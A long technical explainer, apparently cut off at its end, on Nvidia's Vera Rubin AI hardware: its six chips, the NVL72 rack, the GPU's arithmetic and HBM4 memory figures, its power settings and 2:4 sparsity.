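# Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform: its six chips and the design of the NVL72 rack

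## The platform, its six chips and the work they are built for

Vera Rubin, named after the American astronomer, is a generation of data-center hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors. Nvidia presented it in detail in January 2026 at CES, the yearly electronics show in Las Vegas, and shipped it to paying customers in the second half of that year. The platform began with six chips. Five of them go into the Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet, or rack, and the sixth connects racks to one another. Each NVL72 holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI, and 36 central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that direct them.

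AI companies use such hardware for training, which sets a model's internal numbers, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. In a January press release reprinted by Signal Integrity Journal, Nvidia promised savings in both, including inference at as little as a tenth of the cost on Blackwell, the previous generation. Nvidia also announced a smaller product, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which puts eight Rubin GPUs on a board for servers with x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make.

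In *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, its technical account of the design, Nvidia gives the six chips these jobs:

- The Rubin GPU does the model's arithmetic and keeps the data it needs most urgently in very fast memory on its own package.
- The Vera CPU runs the ordinary program code around the model, schedules work for the GPUs and lends them a larger, slower memory.
- The NVLink 6 switch joins the 72 GPUs of a rack so that each can exchange data directly with every other.
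- The ConnectX-9 network adapter links the GPUs to the network outside the rack and controls how fast their data enters it.
- The BlueField-4 data processing unit takes networking, storage and security chores away from the CPUs and GPUs.
- The Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch carries traffic among racks, and among data centers.

In March 2026 Nvidia added a seventh chip, Groq 3, for generating text with very little delay.

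### How a language model runs on many GPUs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a stack of layers, each containing large matrices of numbers called weights. To process a token, the hardware represents it as a vector of several thousand numbers and multiplies that vector by one weight matrix after another. Inference does these multiplications in two phases, which place very different demands on the hardware.

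In prefill, the first phase, the GPU processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. They are known in advance, so it can stack their vectors into a matrix and use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. For a single user, the GPU must fetch every weight the token needs, use each one for one multiplication and one addition, and fetch them all again for the next token.

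A rough calculation shows how far apart the phases are. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops (35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in its 4-bit number format and at 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Dividing the one by the other gives about 1,600 operations for each byte that arrives from memory. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and yields two operations per token, or four operations per byte per token:

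1,600 ÷ 4 = 400 tokens

About 400 tokens therefore have to share each fetched weight before the arithmetic units can run at full speed. A prompt of a few thousand tokens far exceeds that number, so arithmetic limits prefill. One user's decode step supplies a single token and leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle while the GPU waits for memory. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the two phases in the same terms. It adds that Nvidia had designed a separate prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, with cheaper and slower memory because prefill leaves much of the bandwidth of more expensive memory unused. Nvidia has since shelved the chip.

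Operators use the idle arithmetic units by batching, which means running the decode steps of many users together so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. A larger batch takes longer per step, which lowers interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Batching also does not reduce reads of the other large body of data that decode needs.

That other body is the KV cache. In the attention step of each layer, the model compares the current token with all earlier ones and draws information from those that matter. For this it needs two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them at every step would be hugely wasteful, so the GPU stores them. The size of the store, for one conversation, is

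2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side. Take a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and one byte per number. Each token adds about 123 kilobytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens occupies about 12 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 23 such conversations would fill it even if the weights took no room at all. The GPU must also read a conversation's whole cache for each token it generates, and no other user's conversation can share that reading (unless the two begin with the same text). Chu and colleagues point out that the cache grows in proportion to the length of each context and again with the number of users and software agents at work. Long conversations can exhaust the memory's capacity as well as its bandwidth.

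Many recent models use a mixture of experts (MoE), which changes this calculation. The largest matrices in a layer come in many alternative versions, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but every expert must stay in memory, and each processes only a fraction of the tokens. With 256 experts in a layer and 8 used for each token, an expert receives on average one token in 32, or about a dozen from a batch of 400. Giving every expert 400 tokens would require a batch of about 12,800, and no single GPU could hold the KV caches of that many long conversations.

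So the model has to be spread over many GPUs, and there are two common ways to divide it. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. In every MoE layer, after the router has chosen experts for each token, each GPU sends its token vectors to the GPUs that hold those experts, which then send their results back. Any GPU may need to reach any other, and the pattern changes with the text, so the traffic is irregular and bursty.

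Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix into slices instead. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A and the result by a matrix B. (A real layer applies a further function between the two, number by number, which does not disturb the scheme.) Two GPUs can each take half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows:

XAB = XA₁B₁ + XA₂B₂

Each GPU computes one of the two terms independently, but each term is only a partial sum. The GPUs must then add the terms together and distribute the total, an exchange called an all-reduce. Each GPU reads only its own slice of the weights, so several memories supply weights for the same token at once, but the GPUs must wait for the sum in every layer.

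Either way, communication can become the limit, and a GPU with plenty of arithmetic capacity and bandwidth sits idle until data arrives. In decode the messages are often small, so the delay before a message arrives may matter as much as the bandwidth of the link. The network that carries the messages also matters a great deal. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin GPU can send data to other GPUs in its rack about nine times as fast as to the network outside. Engineers call the network inside the rack scale-up and the one among racks scale-out, and they try to keep the exchanges of expert and tensor parallelism on the scale-up network.

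These limits depend on the model, the length of the context and the speed that users expect. A very short prompt can make memory the limit in prefill, and a large enough batch can make arithmetic the limit in parts of decode.

### The Blackwell racks and a change of name

Vera Rubin's rack builds on an earlier one, the GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia announced in 2024. Until then, Nvidia's standard building block had been a chassis of eight GPUs. The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale architecture, but Chu and colleagues disagree because Google had already linked its own AI chips, the TPUs, at that scale. The GB200 rack drew more than 100 kilowatts, too much for many data centers of the time, and Nvidia offered a version that spread the load over two racks. Assembly was also difficult, and according to Chu and colleagues,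 the cables inside the trays were the major point of failure.

The GB300 NVL72 kept the rack and replaced its GPUs with Blackwell Ultra, which has more memory and does dense 4-bit arithmetic (with no values skipped) 50% faster. Vera Rubin keeps the same arrangement of 72 GPU packages and 36 CPUs, on boards that each carry one CPU and two GPUs, which Nvidia calls superchips. Nvidia calls this its third generation of rack-scale architecture, while Chu and colleagues call it the second, presumably because Nvidia counts the GB300 separately.

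Rubin has two Blackwell predecessors, so a speedup quoted "over Blackwell" depends on which one is the baseline. In 4-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU is 3.5 times as fast as the GPU in a GB200 but only about 2.3 times as fast as the one in a GB300.

When Nvidia previewed the present NVL72 rack in 2025, it used the name Vera Rubin NVL144. Each Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon, or dies, and Nvidia was then counting each die as a GPU, so 72 packages made 144 GPUs. Chu and colleagues date the return to counting packages to late December 2025, just before Nvidia confirmed the name NVL72 at CES. The rack had 72 packages under both names. By mid-2026, "NVL144" was also being used for a different rack. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, applies it to Kyber, a later design that was rumored to be slipping from 2027 to 2028.

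### What "codesign" can mean

Nvidia attributes the platform's gains to "extreme co-design", its broad term for planning GPUs, CPUs, networking, security, software, power delivery and cooling as one system instead of optimizing each separately. That description covers at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The least demanding is a matched set, in which Nvidia makes all the main parts and sells them together. Chu and colleagues think this is a competitive strength, because no rival has a comparable range of chips. But it would be a strength even if every chip worked just as well in another company's rack. The chips do not need one another to work, and customers do break up the set. Chu and colleagues expected most hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to replace BlueField-4 with their own networking modules or with a plain ConnectX-9, which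 costs less. Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that Oracle offers Vera CPUs by themselves and plans clusters of Rubin GPUs with Intel Xeon processors as hosts. Nvidia itself announced an HGX board in January that does not use Vera.

Codesign can also mean sizing the parts of a system so that none holds up the rest. Real workloads vary by model, but as an invented example, if a model spends 60% of its time on arithmetic and memory and 40% on communication, tripling the speed of the arithmetic and memory alone makes the whole only 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of communication as well makes it 2.5 times as fast. Nvidia doubled the bandwidth between GPUs and between CPU and GPU. For the outside network, a ConnectX-9 carries the same 800 gigabits per second as its predecessor, so Nvidia installed twice as many per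 GPU. A competent buyer could balance a system in this way with parts from several makers, but Nvidia has the advantage of knowing its own future chips years ahead.

The most demanding meaning is a joint feature, one that works only because Nvidia changed two or more parts to suit each other. Vera and Rubin can treat their separate memories as a single pool because both have circuits for the same link, NVLink-C2C. A standard Xeon host lacks those circuits, so it can't pool its memory with Rubin's in this way, however fast it is. Nvidia describes another joint feature in the network, where ConnectX-9 adapters and Spectrum-6 switches work together to hold back traffic before queues form.

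One way to tell the three apart is to imagine replacing a single Nvidia part with a good one from another maker. If only the price or convenience changes, the original was part of a matched set. If the system slows because the new part has too little bandwidth, the original provided balance, and a faster substitute would restore it. If the system loses a function that no faster substitute would restore, that function was a joint feature. A joint feature may still not explain a gain over Blackwell, because Blackwell may have had it too. Nvidia acknowledges, for example, that its close coupling of CPU and GPU goes back to Grace Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

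### "Full production"

At CES, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced that Vera Rubin was in full production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) reported the remark and noted that the chips would not come out until the second half of the year. Nvidia's press release also said that Vera Rubin was in full production and that products would come from partners later, but it gave no quantities.

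"Full production" has no agreed definition in chip manufacturing and could refer to many stages of the process. A foundry first makes a few silicon wafers from a new design, and engineers test the chips and correct faults. The designer then orders wafers of chips to sell. An advanced wafer spends three months or more in the factory. Other plants then cut it into dies, mount the GPU dies beside stacks of memory in one package, test the packages and solder them to boards. The boards are then assembled into racks, which the customer checks. In January 2026 "full production" could mean that the designs were final and the foundry was making wafers for sale at the planned rate, but not that finished racks were leaving factories in volume, because Nvidia's own availability date was later.

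Later reports support the narrow reading at best. In February, Chu and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia had specified for the GPU's memory, and expected the first units to run somewhat below it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, from August, dates the increase in production of the CPUs, GPUs and other components to the spring. If that is right, the January statement was true only of wafers, if it was true at all.

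Customers received racks for testing in early summer. At the start of June CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, announced that it was the first AI cloud provider to power on a rack, get its parts working together and fully validate it, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Price Surges 14%* (Prior, 2026). Oracle had a rack by the middle of the month but was still preparing it for commercial use, according to a Serbian news item, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* (2026). On July 22, six months after Nvidia had announced "full production", *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) described production as still ramping up, with racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. In late August Nvidia used the phrase "full production" again, for the NVL72 combined with the Groq 3 chip, according to *NVIDIA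 puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026).

The first shipments of racks for revenue also came in August, according to Tom's Hardware. That month, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, forecast that Vera Rubin would bring in about 20% of data-center revenue in the quarter to October 25, or roughly $20 billion. Supermicro, which builds servers and racks around Nvidia's chips, followed with shipments in September. Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reported on October 1 that the rack was available in CoreWeave's cloud. By October 28 it was also available in Oracle's, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

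The forecast held, with sales of the platform reaching $20 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was between 18% and 19% of data-center revenue, slightly below the forecast share because the total that Nvidia announced on November 17, $107.6 billion, was higher than expected. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists racks in operation at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. These are five of the eight companies that Nvidia named in January as among the first to deploy the platform in 2026. Blackwood does not list the other three, Amazon Web Services, Lambda and Nscale, but they may still have racks.

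Sales of $20 billion in one quarter show that volume production was under way by autumn, but not how many racks existed. Blackwood notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, and some of the hardware goes to system makers, who still have to turn it into working racks.

Installation seems to have become faster. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. The shorter time may be due to the new trays, which have no internal cables, or it may owe more to customers' two years of practice with a very similar rack. ASUS planned to raise its rack shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026, but EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 2026 Vera Rubin Rack Ramp Without a Volume Target* (2026) had no figure for the increase. As of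 early December 2026, Nvidia's November results were its latest account of the platform's sales.

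## The Rubin GPU: arithmetic and memory

A Rubin GPU is a package of several pieces of silicon that programs can use as one processor. Two large dies do the arithmetic. Each is about as big as a lithography machine can print in a single exposure (the reticle limit), so Nvidia can fit in more circuitry only by making the circuits smaller or adding more dies. A fast link called NV-HBI (NVIDIA High-Bandwidth Interface) joins the two dies.

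Blackwell has the same basic structure. Chu and colleagues report that for Rubin, Nvidia switched to a 3-nanometer manufacturing process and moved the circuits for outside connections off the compute dies onto separate chiplets. A small chiplet at one end of the package connects to the Vera CPU, and a larger one at the other end connects to the NVLink network inside the rack. These circuits shrink little from one process to the next, so moving them frees scarce area on the compute dies. The package also contains eight stacks of memory, for a total of 12 pieces, which matches the chip count on Nvidia's current specification page.

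The package contains 336 billion transistors, about 60% more than Blackwell. Nvidia's July 2026 article *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* lists 224 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated processing blocks of an Nvidia GPU. Each has four Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, for a total of 896. Each SM also has ordinary arithmetic units for other calculations and its own small, very fast memory. A large central cache keeps recently used data close to the SMs, so they access the memory stacks less often.

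A package of this size can warp as it heats and cools. Chu and colleagues describe a two-part metal lid that spreads the heat and a stiffening frame that Blackwell packages did not have. Nvidia plates the lid with gold because the liquid metal between the lid and the cooling plate would otherwise corrode it.

### Where the 35 petaflops come from

The basic step of matrix multiplication is the multiply-add: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Engineers count it as two operations. According to Chu and colleagues, a Rubin SM performs 32,768 multiply-adds on 4-bit numbers in every clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.38 gigahertz. For the whole GPU that gives

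224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10⁹ ≈ 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

or 35 petaflops. The same calculation for the Blackwell GPU in a GB200 gives about 10 petaflops:

160 × 16,384 × 2 × 1.90 × 10⁹ ≈ 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

Dividing the first line by the second splits the gain into its causes. Rubin has 1.4 times as many SMs, each does twice as much per cycle, and the clock is 1.25 times as fast:

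1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

The doubling contributes most. Nvidia achieved it by widening the Tensor Cores along the K dimension, over which a matrix multiplication sums its products.

These are peak rates, reached only if every Tensor Core has data in every cycle and the clock never drops. They are also dense rates, meaning that no values are skipped. Nvidia's tables list the 35 petaflops as "NVFP4 training", after its 4-bit number format, and list 50 petaflops for inference, a rate that depends on skipping some values. Inference that skips none peaks at 35 petaflops, the same as training.

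### Why other number formats gain less

Nvidia doubled the width of the Tensor Cores only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The table compares peak rates in teraflops (1,000 teraflops make a petaflop). Most of the figures are Nvidia's, but those for Blackwell in FP8 and FP16 are calculated from ratios that Chu and colleagues give.

| Number format | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
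| NVFP4, 4 bits | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5× |
| FP8, 8 bits | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5× |
| FP16 and BF16, 16 bits | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6× |
| FP32, 32 bits, ordinary units | 80 | 130 | 1.6× |
| FP64, 64 bits, ordinary units | 40 | 33 | 0.8× |
| FP64, matrices, emulated | 150 | 200 | 1.3× |

Each SM does about 4,096 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle, as before, so any speedup must come from the extra SMs and the faster clock. Together, these would give a speedup of 1.75 times, somewhat more than the 1.6 times implied by the official rating. The 4-petaflop rating corresponds to a clock of about 2.2 gigahertz, so Nvidia may have assumed a lower clock speed for this format or rounded down.

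The choice saves chip area because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. Doubling the 4-bit and 8-bit units therefore takes far less area than doubling the 16-bit ones. But the choice also commits buyers to narrow formats if they want the full speedup, because a laboratory that still trains in BF16 gets less than half the speedup of one that has moved to FP8. Chu and colleagues interpret the choice as a bet that most training and inference will move away from 16-bit formats.

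Rubin's arithmetic speed depends on the type of number as well as its number of bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 250 trillion operations per second for INT8, the 8-bit integer format, which is one-seventieth of the rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers. A model compressed to 8-bit integers for older hardware would need conversion to another format to run well on Rubin.

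### FP64 by emulation

Simulations of weather, fluids or molecules commonly use FP64, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A Rubin GPU's ordinary FP64 units reach 33 teraflops, less than Blackwell's 40 and slightly less than Hopper's 34. Rubin has more SMs and a faster clock, so Nvidia appears to have halved the FP64 units in each SM, from about 64 multiply-adds per cycle to 32.

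Nvidia uses software to make up for the lost FP64 throughput in matrix multiplication. Hopper had dedicated FP64 matrix hardware that reached 67 teraflops. Blackwell and Rubin instead make several passes through low-precision Tensor Cores and combine the results, a method named after the Japanese researcher Katsuhisa Ozaki.

The principle is that of long multiplication. Someone who can only multiply two-digit numbers can still find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each number into two parts:

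(12 × 100 + 34) × (56 × 100 + 78)

This takes four small products, 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, which are shifted into place and added to give 7,006,652. Ozaki's method splits whole matrices the same way. It writes A as a sum of slices A₁ + A₂ + …, each holding a few of the leading, middle or trailing bits of every entry, and does the same with B. The Tensor Cores then multiply pairs of slices, AᵢBⱼ. Each slice has so few bits that these products and their running totals can be exact. Rounding occurs only when the software adds the partial results together at high precision. The software can also skip pairs of trailing slices whose products are too small to affect the answer.

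Emulation replaces each FP64 multiplication with multiple low-precision ones. At the FP8 rate of 17,500 teraflops, an emulated FP64 rate of 200 teraflops allows about 87 low-precision multiplications per FP64 multiplication. The INT8 rate would allow barely one, so emulation on Rubin must use floating-point formats, although integers are a natural choice for exact slices.

Emulation speeds up only matrix multiplications. Nvidia defends the smaller FP64 units by arguing that other calculations are usually limited by memory, so more arithmetic capacity would sit idle. This is true of many programs. At 33 teraflops and the 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth that Nvidia now specifies, a program has to do about 14 operations on each 8-byte number it fetches before arithmetic becomes the limit. Multiplying a vector by a large matrix of mostly zeros, a common step in simulation, takes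 only two operations per stored number. But a Rubin GPU can be slower than a Blackwell one for programs that do a lot of FP64 arithmetic on little data in some form other than a matrix product.

Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet projects that four Rubin GPUs will run fluid-dynamics and oil-exploration codes three to four times as fast as four Grace Hopper superchips. The projection assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU and 700 for each Hopper GPU, so Rubin's speed per watt of GPU power would be only about 1.2 to 1.6 times Hopper's. The projection also predates a cut in Rubin's memory bandwidth, on which these codes depend heavily.

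### Memory: from 13 to 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second

Rubin's fast memory is HBM4, the fourth main generation of high-bandwidth memory. Each HBM4 stack consists of memory dies connected by vertical wiring that runs through them. The stack sits within millimeters of the GPU die, close enough for thousands of parallel wires to link the two. Rubin has eight stacks, each 12 dies high and holding 36 gigabytes, for a total of 288 gigabytes.

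Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the rate at which each one carries bits. HBM4 has 2,048 data wires per stack, twice as many as the HBM3E in Blackwell. Nvidia's target was 10.8 billion transfers per second on each wire:

8 stacks × 2,048 bits × 10.8 × 10⁹ ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 22 × 10¹² bytes per second

The Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second, 2.75 times Blackwell's 8. The wider interface doubles the bandwidth, and faster signaling accounts for the rest of the increase.

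Nvidia's original target, announced at its GTC conference in March 2025, was much lower at 13 terabytes per second, which needs only about 6.3 billion transfers per second on each wire. Chu and colleagues say that Nvidia then asked memory makers for far higher speeds, well above the HBM4 industry standard, to catch up with the bandwidth of AMD's competing MI450. In February 2026, they forecast that the first GPUs would fall short of the higher target, probably reaching closer to 20 terabytes per second.

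Nvidia kept publishing 22 terabytes per second through the summer, although the June datasheet marked all its figures as preliminary. In August, a slide that Nvidia showed at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design, suggested a lower number. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the slide gave a 100-megawatt data center 800 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's specification page assigns about 40,000 GPUs to such a site. At 22 terabytes per second each, they would total 880 petabytes per second, so the slide's figure works out at about 20 terabytes per second each.

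In late October Nvidia lowered the official memory bandwidth figure to 19.2 terabytes per second, or about 9.4 billion transfers per second on each wire. Amir (2026) writes in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia "quietly edited" the specification sheet. Nvidia then told the technology site Wccftech that the earlier numbers were preliminary architectural targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia also said that independent benchmarks had already used the production specifications, so their results would stand.

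Chu and colleagues correctly expected bandwidth to fall short of the target in initial shipments, but Nvidia's final specification is somewhat lower than they predicted. It is 13% below the January 2026 target, but still 48% above the 2025 plan and 2.4 times Blackwell's bandwidth. The capacity and arithmetic ratings of the GPUs in the NVL72 did not change.

The specifications of the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 fell further. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 terabytes per second. That leaves each GPU with about 250 gigabytes and 16 terabytes per second. Seven working memory stacks instead of eight would give nearly these values, so Nvidia may be using packages with one faulty stack in the NVL8, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. The GPUs in the NVL8 and NVL72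 can no longer be treated as equivalent.

The statement that TecStudio relays gives no cause for the cuts. For HBM4, a likely cause is trouble at the memory makers, since more of their stacks pass inspection when the required speed is lower. In February, Chu and colleagues already considered Micron, one of the three HBM makers, effectively eliminated as a supplier for Rubin, which left only SK Hynix and Samsung.

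Memory is also a large part of a rack's cost. Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory as HBM4 Prices Threaten to Eat 29%*, reports the research firm Bernstein's estimate that HBM4 could reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027. At that price, the 20.7 terabytes in an NVL72 would cost about $1.1 million, or 12% of the $9.1 million at which Bernstein values a rack. The 29% in Zafar's headline is therefore presumably a share of the cost of building a rack, which would have to be about $3.8 million.

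### What the bandwidth means for decode

Single-user decode shows the effect of bandwidth most directly. Take a model with 70 billion weights that uses all of them for every token. In NVFP4 each weight takes 4 bits, and every group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per weight. The model therefore occupies

70 × 10⁹ × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 39 × 10⁹ bytes

or 39 gigabytes, which fits easily on one GPU. Dividing the bandwidth by that size gives an upper limit on speed, because the GPU reads the whole model for each token:

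| Memory bandwidth | Limit for one user |
|---|---|
| 8 TB/s (Blackwell) | about 200 tokens per second |
| 19.2 TB/s (Rubin, final) | about 490 tokens per second |
| 22 TB/s (Rubin, target) | about 560 tokens per second |

The arithmetic for one token would take the Tensor Cores about 4 microseconds at their peak rate, while reading the weights takes about 2,000 microseconds. Making the Tensor Cores 3.5 times as fast therefore barely helps this user, whose whole gain over Blackwell comes from the memory.

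Real speeds are lower, partly because the GPU must also read the KV cache. A 12-gigabyte cache lowers the limit at 19.2 terabytes per second from 490 to about 370. Memory also never delivers its full rated bandwidth, because it has to pause to refresh its cells and loses time when a program jumps between distant addresses. According to Nvidia's July article, how well each program uses the memory system matters more in decode than peak bandwidth.

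The balance between arithmetic and bandwidth matters more when a GPU serves many users at once. To keep the arithmetic units fully busy, enough tokens must share each weight fetched from memory. The cut in Rubin's bandwidth raises the number required from about 400 to about 460. The number for a GB200 is about 310, so Rubin needs larger batches to reach its peak. For a GB300, Rubin's immediate predecessor, it is about 470, close to Rubin's number because Rubin raises arithmetic and bandwidth by nearly the same factor.

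A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as each GPU in the GB300, so it can't hold more conversations at a time, but it can process them faster. Reading the full memory once takes 15 milliseconds on a Rubin GPU and 36 on a GB300 GPU. If every decode step had to read everything in memory, each user would receive at most 67 tokens per second on Rubin and 28 on the GB300.

### The 1,800-watt and 2,300-watt settings

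A Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for the Blackwell models, so part of the 3.5-fold rise in peak arithmetic speed comes from using roughly twice the electricity.

Chu and colleagues explain that the two versions of the GPU described in early supply-chain rumors are the same hardware with two default power settings, which Nvidia offers in software. Max-Q, at 1,800 watts, is meant to give the most work per watt, and Max-P, at 2,300 watts, is meant to give the most work per GPU. Operators can also choose their own limit, up to 2,300 watts.

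The higher setting raises the power draw of a whole rack by about 20%, and Chu and colleagues say performance rises by much less. This is consistent with basic circuit physics. The power a chip spends on switching grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rose in proportion to clock speed, power would grow with the cube of the speed, and the 28% increase from 1,800 to 2,300 watts would make the clock only about 8.5% faster. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so it could use most of that speedup. Single-user decode would gain little, since a faster GPU clock does not speed up the memory.

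Max-P therefore suits an operator with spare electricity and too few GPUs. Where power is the constraint, the same supply can run six racks at Max-Q or five at Max-P, so each Max-P rack would have to be 20% faster for the five to match the six. Several hyperscalers and AI laboratories ran earlier generations below their maximum power for this reason.

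## How 35 petaflops become 50: sparsity and compressed weights

Nvidia rates the GPU at 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training. The inference rating relies on sparsity, meaning that the GPU skips some multiplications. By convention, a sparse rating includes the skipped multiplications.

Nvidia's early labels made the role of sparsity hard to see. Footnotes in its January article label the 35 petaflops "Dense compute" and the 50 "Transformer Engine compute", after the hardware and software that manage low-precision formats in Nvidia's GPUs. A February Nvidia article uses similar wording. By July, Tom's Hardware was listing the 50 petaflops as "with sparsity".

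Chu and colleagues point out that Nvidia gets its fivefold gain over Blackwell by comparing Rubin's 50 petaflops with Blackwell's dense 10. In earlier generations Nvidia advertised a sparse rate twice the dense one, which would be 20 petaflops for the GPU in a GB200. Rubin is therefore 2.5 times as fast as Blackwell when both figures are sparse, and 3.5 times as fast when both are dense.

### 2:4 sparsity in a row of eight numbers

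In 2:4 sparsity, at most two of every four neighboring numbers may differ from zero. Take this row of eight:

0.9, −0.1, 0.2, −1.4 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.8, 0.6

Keeping the two largest numbers in each group of four, regardless of sign, gives

0.9, 0, 0, −1.4 | 0, 0, −0.8, 0.6

The GPU stores only the four remaining numbers, along with a 2-bit code for the position of each. To multiply the row by a column of another matrix, a Tensor Core uses the codes to pick out the four matching numbers in the column, and does four multiplications instead of eight. Nvidia introduced the method in 2020 with its Ampere GPUs. Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, measured speedups of nearly two times on large matrices of 8-bit integers. The method saves less than half the memory because the position codes take up space. With 4-bit numbers, the row shrinks from 32 bits to 24.

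The result is exact only if the deleted numbers were already zero. One way to measure the loss is to square all the numbers and find the deleted ones' share of the total. That share is about 4% in this row. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) calculates an average of 13% for random numbers that follow a bell curve, and notes that storing the remaining numbers more precisely can't recover any of the loss.

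For 4-bit numbers, Blackwell used a coarser pattern. Its hardware divides eight numbers into four adjacent pairs and keeps two whole pairs, which simplifies the position codes (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *SharQ*). In the row above, the best choice is to keep (0.2, −1.4) and (−0.8, 0.6). That deletes 0.9, the second-largest number in the row by magnitude, and raises the loss from 4% to 23%.

Rubin can choose individual 4-bit numbers to keep, which loses less on typical data than Blackwell's pattern does. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Rubin's pattern is not strictly more general, because each pattern allows some choices that the other forbids. For example, Blackwell can keep all four numbers in one half of the row and none in the other, while Rubin must keep two in each half. Nvidia nevertheless describes Rubin's pattern as more general, according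 to ServeTheHome.

### Why few people used it on weights

Nvidia first promoted 2:4 sparsity for weights, which stay fixed after training, so a developer can prune them once in advance. But deleting half of a model's weights damages it, and repairing the damage takes further training. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) say this is why "nobody used" 2:4 sparsity.

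Qin's measurements show that a pruned model needs a lot of retraining to recover. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, solved 55% of a sample of grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test when it ran in 8-bit numbers. Pruning it to the 2:4 pattern without retraining cut that to 3%. A version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens regained all the lost accuracy, but one that Qin retrained on 1 billion tokens solved only 31%. Both retrained versions had nearly the same perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, so perplexity was a poor guide to whether a model had fully recovered.

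Developers also had a better option, halving the number of bits, which in theory doubles throughput just as 2:4 sparsity does. In Qin's tests on three generations of GPUs, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers gave faster and more accurate results than adding sparsity at 16 bits. Sparsity was useful only when a model already ran at the lowest precision the GPU supported. On an H100, Nvidia's Hopper GPU, a retrained sparse model in 8-bit numbers processed prompts 27% faster than the dense one.

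Support for structured sparsity has shrunk accordingly. Chu and colleagues report that AMD removed it from several low-precision formats in its MI355X chip to save silicon area. Qin reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source programs for compressed models, dropped 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because few people relied on it.

### The changing account of "adaptive compression"

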